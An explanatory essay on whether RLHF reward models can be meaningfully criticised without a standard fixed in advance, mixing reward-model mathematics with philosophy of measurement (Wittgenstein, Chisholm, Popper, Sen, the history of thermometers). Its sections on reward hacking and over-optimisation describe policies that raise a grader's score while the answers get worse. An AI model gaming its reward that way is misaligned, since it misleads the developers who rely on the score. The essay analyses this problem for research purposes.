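# Can a learned reward model be criticised without an independent standard fixed in advance?

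## How a reward model's score comes to define success

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text. At this stage they make poor assistants. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an untuned Llama 3.1, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then continues with Florida's governor, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through *post-training*, much of which is reinforcement learning: the model writes answers to prompts, something scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Whatever assigns the score is the *grader*. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for producing answers to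 prompts.

Apart from a penalty described below, only the score distinguishes good answers from bad ones in this process. The choice of grader therefore determines most of what the policy learns.

### Kinds of grader

When a task has a checkable answer, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer to a mathematical problem with the known result, or run a generated program against tests. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide lists exact string matching, text similarity and custom Python code among its graders, each of which returns a grade between 0 and 1. When an AI agent carries out a task step by step, the score can come from the outcome, such as a win in a game or a visible change on a screen.

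Many requests have no checkable answer. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two competent poems, but nobody can look up which is better the way they can look up who is president. For such tasks developers rely on human judgement, usually indirectly. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns to score answers from records of people choosing between them. A *model judge* is a language model instructed to grade answers. OpenAI describes this as prompting a separate model to grade the outputs of the one in training. A *rubric* breaks quality down into a checklist. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), every criterion has a weight, a model judge awards anything from zero to the full weight on each, and the grade is the total awarded divided by the total available. An answer that earns 5 out of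 5, 1 out of 3 and 0 out of 2 gets a grade of 0.6.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes automatic checks as reliable but limited to outcomes that a program can check, and preference-based reward models as applicable almost anywhere but potentially opaque. Rubrics make the criteria explicit, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training still depends strongly on the quality of the model that applies them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of these methods by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), says that the scores of both reward models and model judges "remain proxies for the intended objective". Reward models are the hardest of these to criticise because nobody writes down their criteria.

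### From choices between answers to a score

Training a reward model starts with collecting choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The contractors agreed with one another a little under three-quarters of the time.

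Since people disagree, developers treat each choice as a matter of probability. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger of two items wins more often, though not always. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

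The function σ turns a gap between scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a very large gap gives nearly 100%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts people will prefer A 73% of the time.

To find the scores, developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this quantity is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B, so a choice that contradicts the current scores adds more to the average. If 73 people out of 100 choose A, the average is lowest when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than B's.

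The developer then freezes the network, which will score any answer to any prompt, including answers unlike any the contractors compared. A developer can repeat the process by collecting new choices on the new policy's answers. OpenAI did some of this, but most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained against the score.

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives A 7 and B 6, but the gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. No number of further comparisons between answers to that prompt could distinguish the two sets of scores, so the data never fix the score's zero point for a prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general result that two reward functions predict exactly the same choices if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

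No score marks the point at which an answer becomes good enough, because the reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and people may be choosing the better of two terrible ones. Those choices also don't establish whether an answer that scores 7 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 3 on another. OpenAI's researchers set the zero by convention, shifting all the scores so that the demonstration answers written by their contractors averaged 0. A developer can still compare two policies on the same prompts, because any unknown constant in a prompt's scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

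### Training a policy against the score

With the reward model frozen, the developer trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those answers. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to answers that the starting model would seldom give. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

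According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. It also limits *over-optimisation*, which is training that keeps raising the score after the answers have stopped improving. Developers who include the penalty already concede that they trust the score only within a certain range.

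The objective has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The reason is short. For a single prompt the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the best available policy is the one that makes it zero, namely π* itself. Real training algorithms only approach this solution, but it shows where they are heading.

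If the scores are again 2 and 1, and the starting model has only those two answers and gives them equally often, the best policy gives A 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. If the starting model instead gives A only once in a thousand tries, the best policy at β = 0.1 still gives it about 96% of the time. A one-point lead, which means people would prefer A only 73% of the time, has made a rare answer the usual one. If the reward model has overrated A, nearly every answer now reflects that mistake.

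Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the policy here either. It multiplies each answer's weight by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels, so training never exposes the missing zero point. Multiplying every score by some factor can change the policy, however. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that this has the same effect as dividing β by that factor. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies.

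Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula for the best policy under a given reward, so that a policy determines a reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Their method fits the policy directly to people's choices, and the fitted policy still implies a score, β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

A developer can also use a score without further training. In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that chat companies often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, where they use extra computation on each reply. A larger N selects more strongly for a high score. The best of a thousand answers will be one that the reward model rates exceptionally highly, whether or not a person would.

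### Three jobs for one score

Besides using the score as a training signal, developers can use it to measure progress, for example by comparing this week's model with last week's or choosing which saved version to keep. They can also use it to decide whether a model is good enough to release to the public or a result is good enough to announce. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics perform the same task, assessing the quality of a model's output, and that the two research fields should borrow each other's methods. He also argues that neither should replace the other, because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

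Once a reward model has been built for training, it is tempting to use it for evaluation too, because it is already there and costs far less than asking people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers also used its score to choose among versions of the model they had trained on demonstrations, and to decide which of two researchers had written the better opening text for steering GPT-3. Their main evidence that InstructGPT was better, though, came from people's ratings, on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

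Bhattarai and colleagues went further in combining the jobs. They trained a small language model to answer scientific questions, using another model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the judge that applied the rubrics. They also used this judge's scores to choose which saved version of the policy to report and to calculate the headline result. On questions kept out of training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available marks, against 26.1% for the starting model. Testing on new questions guards against a policy that has merely memorised the old ones, but it cannot expose a fault in the judge, because a habit that wins undeserved marks on old questions will win them on new ones as well. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not rule out a policy that has learned to exploit this particular judge, and that they have not yet measured how well the judge agrees with people.

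The paper also reports tests that the judge did not mark. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These figures come from a single training run without error bars, but they matter because the rest of the evidence for the new model is a rise in the score it was trained to raise.

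A company might have only a reward model's score by which to judge its policy. It trains the policy on the score, tracks progress by it, and releases the policy when the score passes a threshold. If an engineer then objects that the answers have got worse even though the score has risen, the company can check the objection only against the score that the engineer disputes. Passing the threshold doesn't settle the matter, because the choices behind the score never gave any level of it a meaning.

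Evaluating a policy with a different grader from the one used in training can reveal disagreements that a single score would hide. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes a policy for caregiver conversations that was trained against a judge from the Qwen family of models, while the final evaluation used only Claude Opus 4.7, a model from another company. In one run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating from its own grader rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over 140 training steps, while its rating from a separate reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The numbers alone do not establish which grader was wrong, and the paper does not claim that people would see the fall as a decline in quality. An engineer who relies on the reference judge therefore needs separate evidence that it is reliable.

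### The score and its purpose

The engineer can reply better by appealing to the reward model's purpose than by citing a second number. The company built the reward model to get answers that help people, and the score was a means to that. The score can diverge from that purpose at several points. Users wrote most of InstructGPT's prompts, and the contractors had to guess what those users wanted. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the contractors put helpfulness first while producing the training data, but for the final evaluation OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A reward model could therefore have reproduced the contractors' training choices perfectly and still have missed what OpenAI cared about most.

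*Reward hacking* is getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. In an early case that Gehrmann recalls, researchers trained text generators on scores that measured how many words an output shared with a reference text, and the generators learned to produce text that scored very well but was not fluent. Judged by the score alone, this was a success, so to call it a hack someone had to read the text and appeal to the score's purpose.

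Any reader could see that fault. It is much less clear what a critic could judge a learned reward model against, because developers build one precisely where nobody has managed to write down what a good answer is. An *independent standard* is any basis for judging a grader other than the grader's own scores. Can a developer meaningfully say that a reward model is wrong without having settled on such a standard before anyone looks at the model?

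## The argument that criticism needs a prior standard

An engineer who appeals to a reward model's purpose still has to say which of its scores miss that purpose, and how anyone could tell. One argument concludes that the engineer cannot do this without a standard settled before anyone looks at the reward model:

1. To call a grader wrong about an answer is to say that its verdict differs from the right verdict.
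2. A critic can say this meaningfully only with some way of telling what the right verdict is.
3. The grader cannot supply that way of telling, because its verdict is the one in dispute.
4. The critic therefore needs a standard that is independent of the grader.
5. The critic must already have this standard when examining the grader, or there would be nothing to compare its verdicts with.
6. So nobody can meaningfully criticise a grader without an independent standard fixed in advance.

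The argument covers every grader, but it causes the most trouble for reward models. An engineer can check a program that marks arithmetic by redoing the sums, but no calculation can check the score a reward model gives a poem. A company that accepts the argument must either write down what makes a poem good, which it trained the reward model to avoid doing, or stop asking whether the reward model is right.

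### The standard metre

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known illustrations of these steps. In §50 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he considers the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre, and suggests that nobody can say that it is one metre long or that it is not. Measuring a table in metres ultimately means comparing it with the bar, and comparing the bar with itself would tell nobody anything. On this view, the bar is not among the things people measure because it is what they measure with, not because it has some strange property. In a later remark, Wittgenstein imagines someone who claims to know how tall he is and proves it by laying his hand on top of his head.

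A company could give a reward model the same role by declaring that "a good answer" means an answer that this model scores highly. The engineer's complaint and the company's own claim that the model is accurate would then both be empty, because a score cannot be accurate or inaccurate about a quality it defines.

In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke objected that if the stick is 39.37 inches long, it is surely one metre long. Salmon (1988) quotes the objection at length in *How to Measure the Standard Metre*. Kripke held that people can use the stick's length at a particular moment to pick out the length they call a "metre", without making the stick part of what the word means. Had someone heated the stick beforehand, it would have been longer than a metre at that moment. Salmon adds that someone who had only heard of the stick could introduce the word in this way while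 being badly mistaken about how long a metre is.

By the same reasoning, a company could use its reward model to point to a quality, call that quality helpfulness, and still admit that the reward model sometimes misjudges it. But pointing can be ambiguous. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, recounts Wittgenstein's example of a person who points at a pencil and says "tove", which might mean pencil, yellow, wooden or many other things. Similarly, high-scoring answers may all be helpful, long and confident. No one can tell which of these qualities the company was pointing at until it says what it wanted the scores for. The company may also be mistaken about which quality its scores track, like the person who has never seen the stick.

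Real measurement never depended on a single bar in the way the illustration suggests. Müller (2023), in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*, argues that Wittgenstein did not endorse the claim about the bar and used it only to illustrate a point about names. He supposes that the bar falls off a table and bends, losing 0.1% of its length. If "metre" meant the length of that bar, the fall would have increased both the distance from London to New York and the speed of sound. Specialists in measurement had made copies partly to guard against such accidents. By comparing the bar that became the standard in 1889 with its copies, they found that it had shrunk by half a thousandth of a millimetre. They could detect this because a network of bars and methods of comparison served as the standard in practice, although the law assigned that role to one bar. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes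 a similar history for thermometers.

Philosophers still argue about who was right. Gustafsson, Kuusela and Mácha (2024), in *Engaging Kripke with Wittgenstein*, note that Wittgenstein and Kripke used the bar to make different points, and contributors to the volume disagree about whether the two positions conflict at all. Applied to graders, the illustration rests on the condition that the score defines what a good answer is. If it does, criticism is empty. But a company that built its reward model to get answers that help people has not defined good answers by their score, whatever it says later when the score is rising.

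### The diary and the morning paper

The demand for a way of telling what is right comes from §258 of *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" on every day that he has a certain sensation. He has defined the sign only by concentrating on the sensation, so when he decides whether the same sensation has returned, he has only his impression on the day to judge by. In that case, he writes, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and so it makes no sense to talk about being right.

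In §265 Wittgenstein gives an example of a check that adds nothing. Someone unsure when a train leaves tries to confirm the time by calling up a mental image of the timetable. If the image itself cannot be tested, it cannot confirm the memory. Wittgenstein compares this with buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

If a company runs the same frozen reward model over its answers again, it learns nothing new about whether the scores are right, just as buying a second copy of a newspaper wouldn't confirm a story in the first. Training a second reward model on the same recorded choices is slightly better, because it could expose an accident of training. But if the contractors who made those choices consistently mistook confidence for accuracy, both models would learn the mistake and agree about it.

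Law thinks a verdict can be right or wrong even if no check is possible. Law's example is a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in a diary on days when he sees a rat. After several weeks he begins to wonder whether the mark stands for days with a rat or days without one. He made no note of its meaning and has nobody to ask. Yet he has been using it consistently, and if he goes on writing it when he sees a rat, he will be using it correctly. Law uses the example against an interpretation of Wittgenstein on which there is no rule unless someone could, at least in principle, check whether they are following it.

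The prisoner example shows that the second step of the numbered argument is too strong, since a reward model can overrate an answer even if nobody is in a position to notice. But to persuade the company to stop training, the engineer needs some reason to think that these particular scores are wrong, not just that they could be. For that, the engineer needs less than "a way of telling what the right verdict is", which suggests a procedure that would settle every case. A reason can be partial and fallible, and can bear on a single answer.

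### Starting from rules or from cases

A critic who gives even a fallible reason can be asked how they know it is a good one. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic of the second or third century, generalised this question in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* into what philosophers call the problem of the criterion. People who disagree about what is true need a criterion to settle the matter, but they also disagree about criteria, and they cannot settle that disagreement without already having an agreed criterion. Someone who defends a criterion by appealing to the criterion itself argues in a circle. Someone who appeals to a further criterion must then defend that one, and so on without end. And anyone who simply asserts a criterion must allow an opponent to assert a different one.

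A company that defends its reward model by saying that the scores match its contractors' choices must say why it trusts the contractors. It might answer that experts reviewed a sample of their work, but then it must say why it trusts the experts.

The difficulty also counts against the argument that criticism needs a prior standard. If "standard" replaces "grader" in the numbered steps, it follows that nobody can criticise a standard without another one fixed even earlier. Someone who insists on a prior standard must eventually accept one that nothing has justified. A defender can fairly reply that a standard need not be justified before it is used, since a carpenter can measure a table without first measuring the ruler. But if a critic may start from an unjustified rule, the defender has to explain why a critic may not start from an unjustified judgement about one answer.

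In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1973), the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know something? An answer to either would help with the other. He compared this to sorting apples. To separate good apples from bad ones, it seems that you need a criterion of a good apple. But to check that criterion, it seems that you must already be able to recognise some good apples. *Methodists* start with a criterion and accept whatever verdicts it gives. *Particularists* start with cases they are confident about and look for a criterion that fits them. Sceptics say that we can't answer either question without first answering the other, so we can't answer them at all.

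Chisholm was a particularist. He thought methodists had no good answer when someone asked where their criterion came from, and that a criterion adopted without looking at cases might force them to give up things they plainly knew. He also admitted that his position begged the question against the sceptic, and thought every other answer would too.

A particularist would examine a reward model through cases like this one. A user writes that their mother has died and asks for help in telling relatives. One answer is a short, plain message. The other is a cheerful list of five tips for productive grieving. The reward model gives the list the higher score. An engineer who reads both may judge the list to be worse, and be more confident in that judgement than in any rule about what makes an answer good. If a colleague proposed a definition of quality that made the list the better answer, the engineer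 would reject the definition. The engineer's judgement about the list does not come from the score, and the engineer need not have formed it, or written down anything that implies it, before seeing the two answers.

The company is badly placed to object to this way of arguing. Someone who writes a rubric proceeds like a methodist, choosing the criteria first and deriving verdicts from them. Training a reward model starts instead from judgements about particular pairs of responses. If a single judgement has no weight until someone has stated a standard, then the thousands of judgements used to train the reward model have no weight either.

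Under particularism, the engineer can point to a bad verdict, but this shows only that the reward model erred on one pair of answers. Because people often disagree about which answer is better, any reward model's verdicts will contradict the judgements of many sensible people on many pairs. To show that the model is a bad grader, or worse than a rival, the engineer needs a set of cases chosen without regard to whether the reward model failed on them. The engineer will also have no firm view on many pairs, or will meet a colleague who is equally sure of the opposite view. Chisholm's approach explains how criticism can start, but not what to do when two confident particularists disagree.

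### Finding errors without knowing the truth

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, rejected the demand for a secure starting point. *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, a lecture he gave in 1960, describes a reader who doubts a report in *The Times* that the Prime Minister is returning to London early. The reader could try to trace the report to its ultimate source by asking who took the telephone call, how that person recognised the voice, and so on, but each answer raises several new questions. It is more sensible to ring a friend in the Prime Minister's office and find out whether the report is true. Popper proposed that philosophers ask how people can hope to detect and eliminate error, rather than which sources of knowledge are the most reliable. He said that we have no criterion of truth, but that we have criteria that can, with luck, reveal mistakes. For example, an inconsistency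 in a set of statements proves that at least one of them is false, even though consistency would not prove them all true.

Some faults in graders show up as inconsistencies. Suppose a model judge prefers answer A when it reads A first, and answer B when it reads B first. At least one of those verdicts is wrong, and both are if the answers are equally good. A critic can detect this error without any opinion about the answers, so the second step of the numbered argument is false as it stands.

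Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, explains why using a grader's own verdicts against it is not circular. An argument that assumes its own conclusion proves nothing, but an argument can refute a claim by assuming it and deriving a contradiction. The critic assumes the grader's verdicts are all correct and shows that they contradict one another. The company cannot defend the grader in the same way, because consistent verdicts may all be mistaken.

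Looking for self-contradictions in a reward model reveals only some of its faults. A grader that scored answers by their word count would be consistent but useless. A reward model that scores answers one at a time will never rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because numbers always have a consistent order. To find a contradiction in its scores, the critic has to add an outside premise, for example that a blank line at the end of an answer makes it neither better nor worse. Most people would grant that premise, but it is a judgement about quality that does not come from the reward model.

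Popper's telephone call also depends on something outside the newspaper, since the friend in the Prime Minister's office is useful because they did not learn the news from *The Times*. Popper gave up the idea that any source has final authority, but he still thought of a check as separate from what it checks, and he kept the idea of truth. He explains in the lecture that admitting we make mistakes means admitting there is something we can fall short of. This agrees with the first step of the numbered argument, that calling a verdict wrong means saying it differs from the right one. Popper denies only that a critic must be able to identify the right verdict first.

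Is there a truth about which of two poems, or two messages of condolence, is better? Popper took up standards of conduct in "Facts, Standards and Truth", a 1961 addendum to his book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. According to the chapter of the same name in an online guide to the book, Popper thought that people can learn about standards by trial and error without a criterion of the good, just as they learn about facts without a criterion of truth. He thought they cannot do without intuition, though it often misleads them. But he saw one important difference between standards and facts. People create a standard, such as a set of traffic rules, by deciding to adopt it, whereas adopting a hypothesis does not create a fact that makes it true.

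A reward model involves both. It embodies a hypothesis about which answers people would choose, and new choices can refute that hypothesis. When the company trains its policy on the model's scores, it also decides to make those scores the target, but this decision does not make high-scoring answers any better. According to the same summary, Popper remarked that our likes and dislikes are themselves facts, which we can evaluate like any others. So a company can ask both whether its reward model predicts the contractors' preferences and whether it ought to follow those preferences. A reward model can accurately predict preferences that the company ought not to follow, as InstructGPT's could have done.

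Popper's approach needs protection against people who will not accept a refutation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry recounts an early objection by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, that anyone can rescue a theory from contrary evidence with an improvised excuse. Popper replied that scientists should follow rules that forbid such rescues. He also conceded that they accept the observations used in a refutation only by an agreement they can reopen. A company can likewise rescue any reward model by calling each reader who disagrees with it careless, and sometimes the reader was careless. Popper's appeal to criticism does not by itself settle how many such excuses are too many, and the encyclopedia reports that his student Joseph Agassi asked for a way to separate effective from ineffective criticism.

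### Ranking two answers without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen also questioned the need for a prior standard. *The Idea of Justice* (2009) is partly a reply to theories that begin by describing a perfectly just society. Sen argued that such a description is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding which of two real societies is more just. People can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Being told that the *Mona Lisa* is the ideal picture does not help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Asking which option is closer to the ideal does not help either, because a person who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red.

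This suits reward models, because they learn from comparisons and their scores have no fixed zero. When the reward model ranks the list of grieving tips above the plain message, the engineer can say that the plain message is better without describing a perfect message of condolence. They can also say that this week's policy gives worse answers than last week's, or that one reward model makes fewer mistakes than another, without having seen a perfect policy or reward model.

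However, people who compare two mountains without thinking about Everest are still comparing their heights. On Sen's argument, a comparison doesn't need an ideal, but it still needs some respect in which one thing is better than another. Answers can usually be compared in several respects. Sen describes three children who quarrel over a flute: only one can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. He thought each had a serious claim, and that reasonable people might never settle on a complete ranking. Similarly, if one answer is more accurate and another is kinder, a critic may have no grounds for calling either ranking wrong. The critic does have grounds if the higher-ranked answer is worse in every respect that matters. A reward model nevertheless puts every pair of answers in a definite order, including pairs that careful people would decline to rank.

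A company also can't determine from comparisons whether its policy is good enough to release, because someone has to say what counts as acceptable.

### Senses of "independent" and "fixed in advance"

These replies weaken different parts of the argument, partly because its two main terms are ambiguous. A standard may be independent of a grader in three senses. It may have a *different source*, coming from people, data or instruments other than those that produced the grader. It may make *different errors*, so that it is wrong about different answers than the grader is. Or it may have a *different meaning*, so that the quality it concerns is not defined as whatever the grader scores highly.

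Different sources can contain the same errors. Popper pointed out that historians may all agree because they relied on the same spurious document. Conversely, a contractor who rereads two answers the next morning may catch their own slip from the night before.

A calculation shows why errors matter more than sources. Suppose a grader picks the worse of two answers in 20% of pairs, a human check does so in 5%, and the two sets of mistakes fall independently of each other. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

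0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.19 + 0.04 = 23%

of pairs. In 0.19/0.23 of those disagreements, or about 83%, the grader is the one at fault. The check is fallible, and each disagreement is still good evidence against the grader. Now suppose instead that the check also errs in 20% of pairs, and always in the same ones as the grader. They will never disagree, although both are wrong about one pair in five. Disagreements alone do not reveal which of these situations a critic is in, so the critic also needs some reason to believe that the check is accurate and that it fails in different places.

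"Fixed in advance" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a standard *exists beforehand*, that someone has *written it down beforehand*, or that it is *closed to revision*, so that nothing learned while examining the grader can change it. A standard can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three. The purpose of a message of condolence exists before anyone grades one, whether or not anyone writes it down. A rubric that its authors correct whenever it gives absurd results is written down but open to revision.

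The argument shows that "good" must mean something other than "high-scoring". If the two meant the same thing, "the reward model is wrong about this answer" would contradict itself, as the metre bar example illustrates. The morning paper example shows that evidence against a grader must not share all of the grader's errors. The argument does not show that this evidence must come from outside the grader, since a judge's own verdicts are evidence against it if they change with the order of the answers.

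The argument supports only the weakest sense of "fixed in advance", and only for one kind of criticism. Saying that a reward model *failed* at its task implies that its purpose existed before the failure. But if a company decides today that it wants brief answers, a reward model that favoured long ones yesterday has become unsuitable, though it was not mistaken. Calling it unsuitable requires a standard only at the time of the criticism. Even a purpose that existed beforehand may have been too vague to settle a given case until someone read the answers. Reading them can also change what people want, which researchers call criteria drift.

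The numbered steps don't require the standard to be written down, and the engineer who read the two messages of condolence had not written one. The standard can also be open to revision. In §56 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein notes that people sometimes trust their memory and say that a colour sample has faded. At other times they distrust it, as when a colour looks brighter than they remember but they know it comes from two chemicals that always combine to give the same colour. Memory and the sample can each be used to correct the other, and neither is the final authority.

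A critic who adjusts the standard each time it conflicts with their impression of an answer is in the same position as the diary's writer. Whatever seems right to them will be right, and their disagreement with the reward model will carry no more weight than the score does. The standard therefore has to stay fixed during any particular check. Writing it down before looking at the scores helps keep it fixed and lets other people see whether the critic has changed it. This precaution guards against the critic's bias and self-deception, which is a strong practical reason to take it, but a criticism made without it can still be meaningful and correct.

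## How thermometers and the kilogram were corrected

Scientists have been in the engineer's position with much simpler instruments. In the eighteenth century, nobody had a thermometer they knew to be accurate. Until 2019, a single metal cylinder defined the kilogram, so there was no more authoritative standard to weigh it against. Scientists still found faults in both cases, though they could not always tell which object had them.

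### Thermometers that disagree

A simple thermometer shows how far a liquid has risen in a tube. To convert that height into a temperature, we need to know how the liquid expands as it warms. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Chang calls the resulting difficulty the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means relating to laws). NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, explain that scientists want to measure a quantity X but can observe only another quantity Y, so they need a law X = f(Y). To test the law, they must compare values of Y with values of X, but they have no values of X until they trust the law.

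Suppose that thermometer makers mark 0 where the liquid stands in freezing water and 100 where it stands in boiling water, and divide the space between into equal degrees. This guarantees that all their thermometers agree at the two ends, but not in the middle:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by testing them at a temperature he could calculate. A mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should be exactly halfway between the two temperatures, which was 40 on De Luc's scale of 0 to 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury.

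De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. The chemist John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, argued that mixtures of hot and cold water must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, with yet another theory, argued that they must be cooler. To find out who was right about heat, they would have needed a thermometer they could trust.

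### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault used a test that required much less theory. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type should at least agree with one another, which Regnault called *comparability*. To test for it, he varied a feature of the thermometer's construction that should make no difference and compared the readings at the same temperature.

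Regnault compared four mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. When an air thermometer read 150°C, their readings were within 0.6 degrees of one another. At 250°C they were spread over almost 3 degrees, and at 350°C the two for which he had readings showed 354°C and 360.5°C. He then compared thermometers filled with air at different densities. Up to about 340°C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

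The test ruled out the claim that a mercury thermometer shows the true temperature whatever glass it is made of. Two mercury thermometers that read 354 and 360.5 in the same conditions cannot both be right, and Regnault could tell this without knowing the true temperature. He needed only the premise that a physical property has a single value in a given situation, which Chang calls the *principle of single value*. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove the principle, but that we cannot accept something as real if it violates it.

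Regnault had not shown that the air thermometer was right. A thermometer filled with another gas read 317.7 when the air thermometer read 320.7. If both types had been perfectly comparable, he could not have used the test to choose between them. A batch of broken thermometers stuck at 20 would also pass, so comparability is only worth testing in instruments that already respond to heat. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, adds that someone could always think of one more feature to vary, and that investigators had to judge when they had seen enough agreement to carry on.

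Regnault even used mercury thermometers in his air thermometers, to measure the air temperature in some thin connecting tubes. According to NYU's notes, Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held so little air that an error there would barely change the result, and that mercury thermometers agreed well with one another at lower temperatures. An instrument with known faults can help test another if those faults are small where it is used.

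Regnault's evidence came entirely from the thermometers he was testing. The test worked because thermometers of the same type made different errors, and because "temperature" did not mean "whatever this mercury thermometer reads". He required the thermometers to agree throughout the test, but he had no true temperature to fix in advance.

### Building on a standard and then correcting it

Chang calls the wider process *epistemic iteration*. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to correct or replace the standard.

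In The HPS Podcast's interview *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang begins the thermometer's history with bodily sensation. People first trusted a tube of liquid as a sign of warmth because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. The tube gives one reading for the lukewarm water. Scientists came to trust the tube over their hands, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with sensation.

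The same thing happened at the extremes of the scale, where familiar thermometers fail. A mercury thermometer, for example, can't measure temperatures below mercury's freezing point. Granados Mateo describes how the French physicist Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer, a thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) and several alcohol thermometers at very low temperatures. None of them had a secure foundation in that range, but their results converged on about −40°C for mercury's freezing point.

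One possible objection is that coherence is easy to achieve, since people might adjust their instruments until they all agree, without the readings corresponding to anything outside the instruments. A case in Chang's own history lends this objection some support. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. NYU's notes on a later chapter quote Chang's judgement that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

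Chang accepts much of this objection. He thinks iteration can reach a dead end, as alchemy did, and that it produces stability when it succeeds. He does not describe this progress as getting closer to the truth, because nobody can check a thermometer's readings against a temperature known without any measurement.

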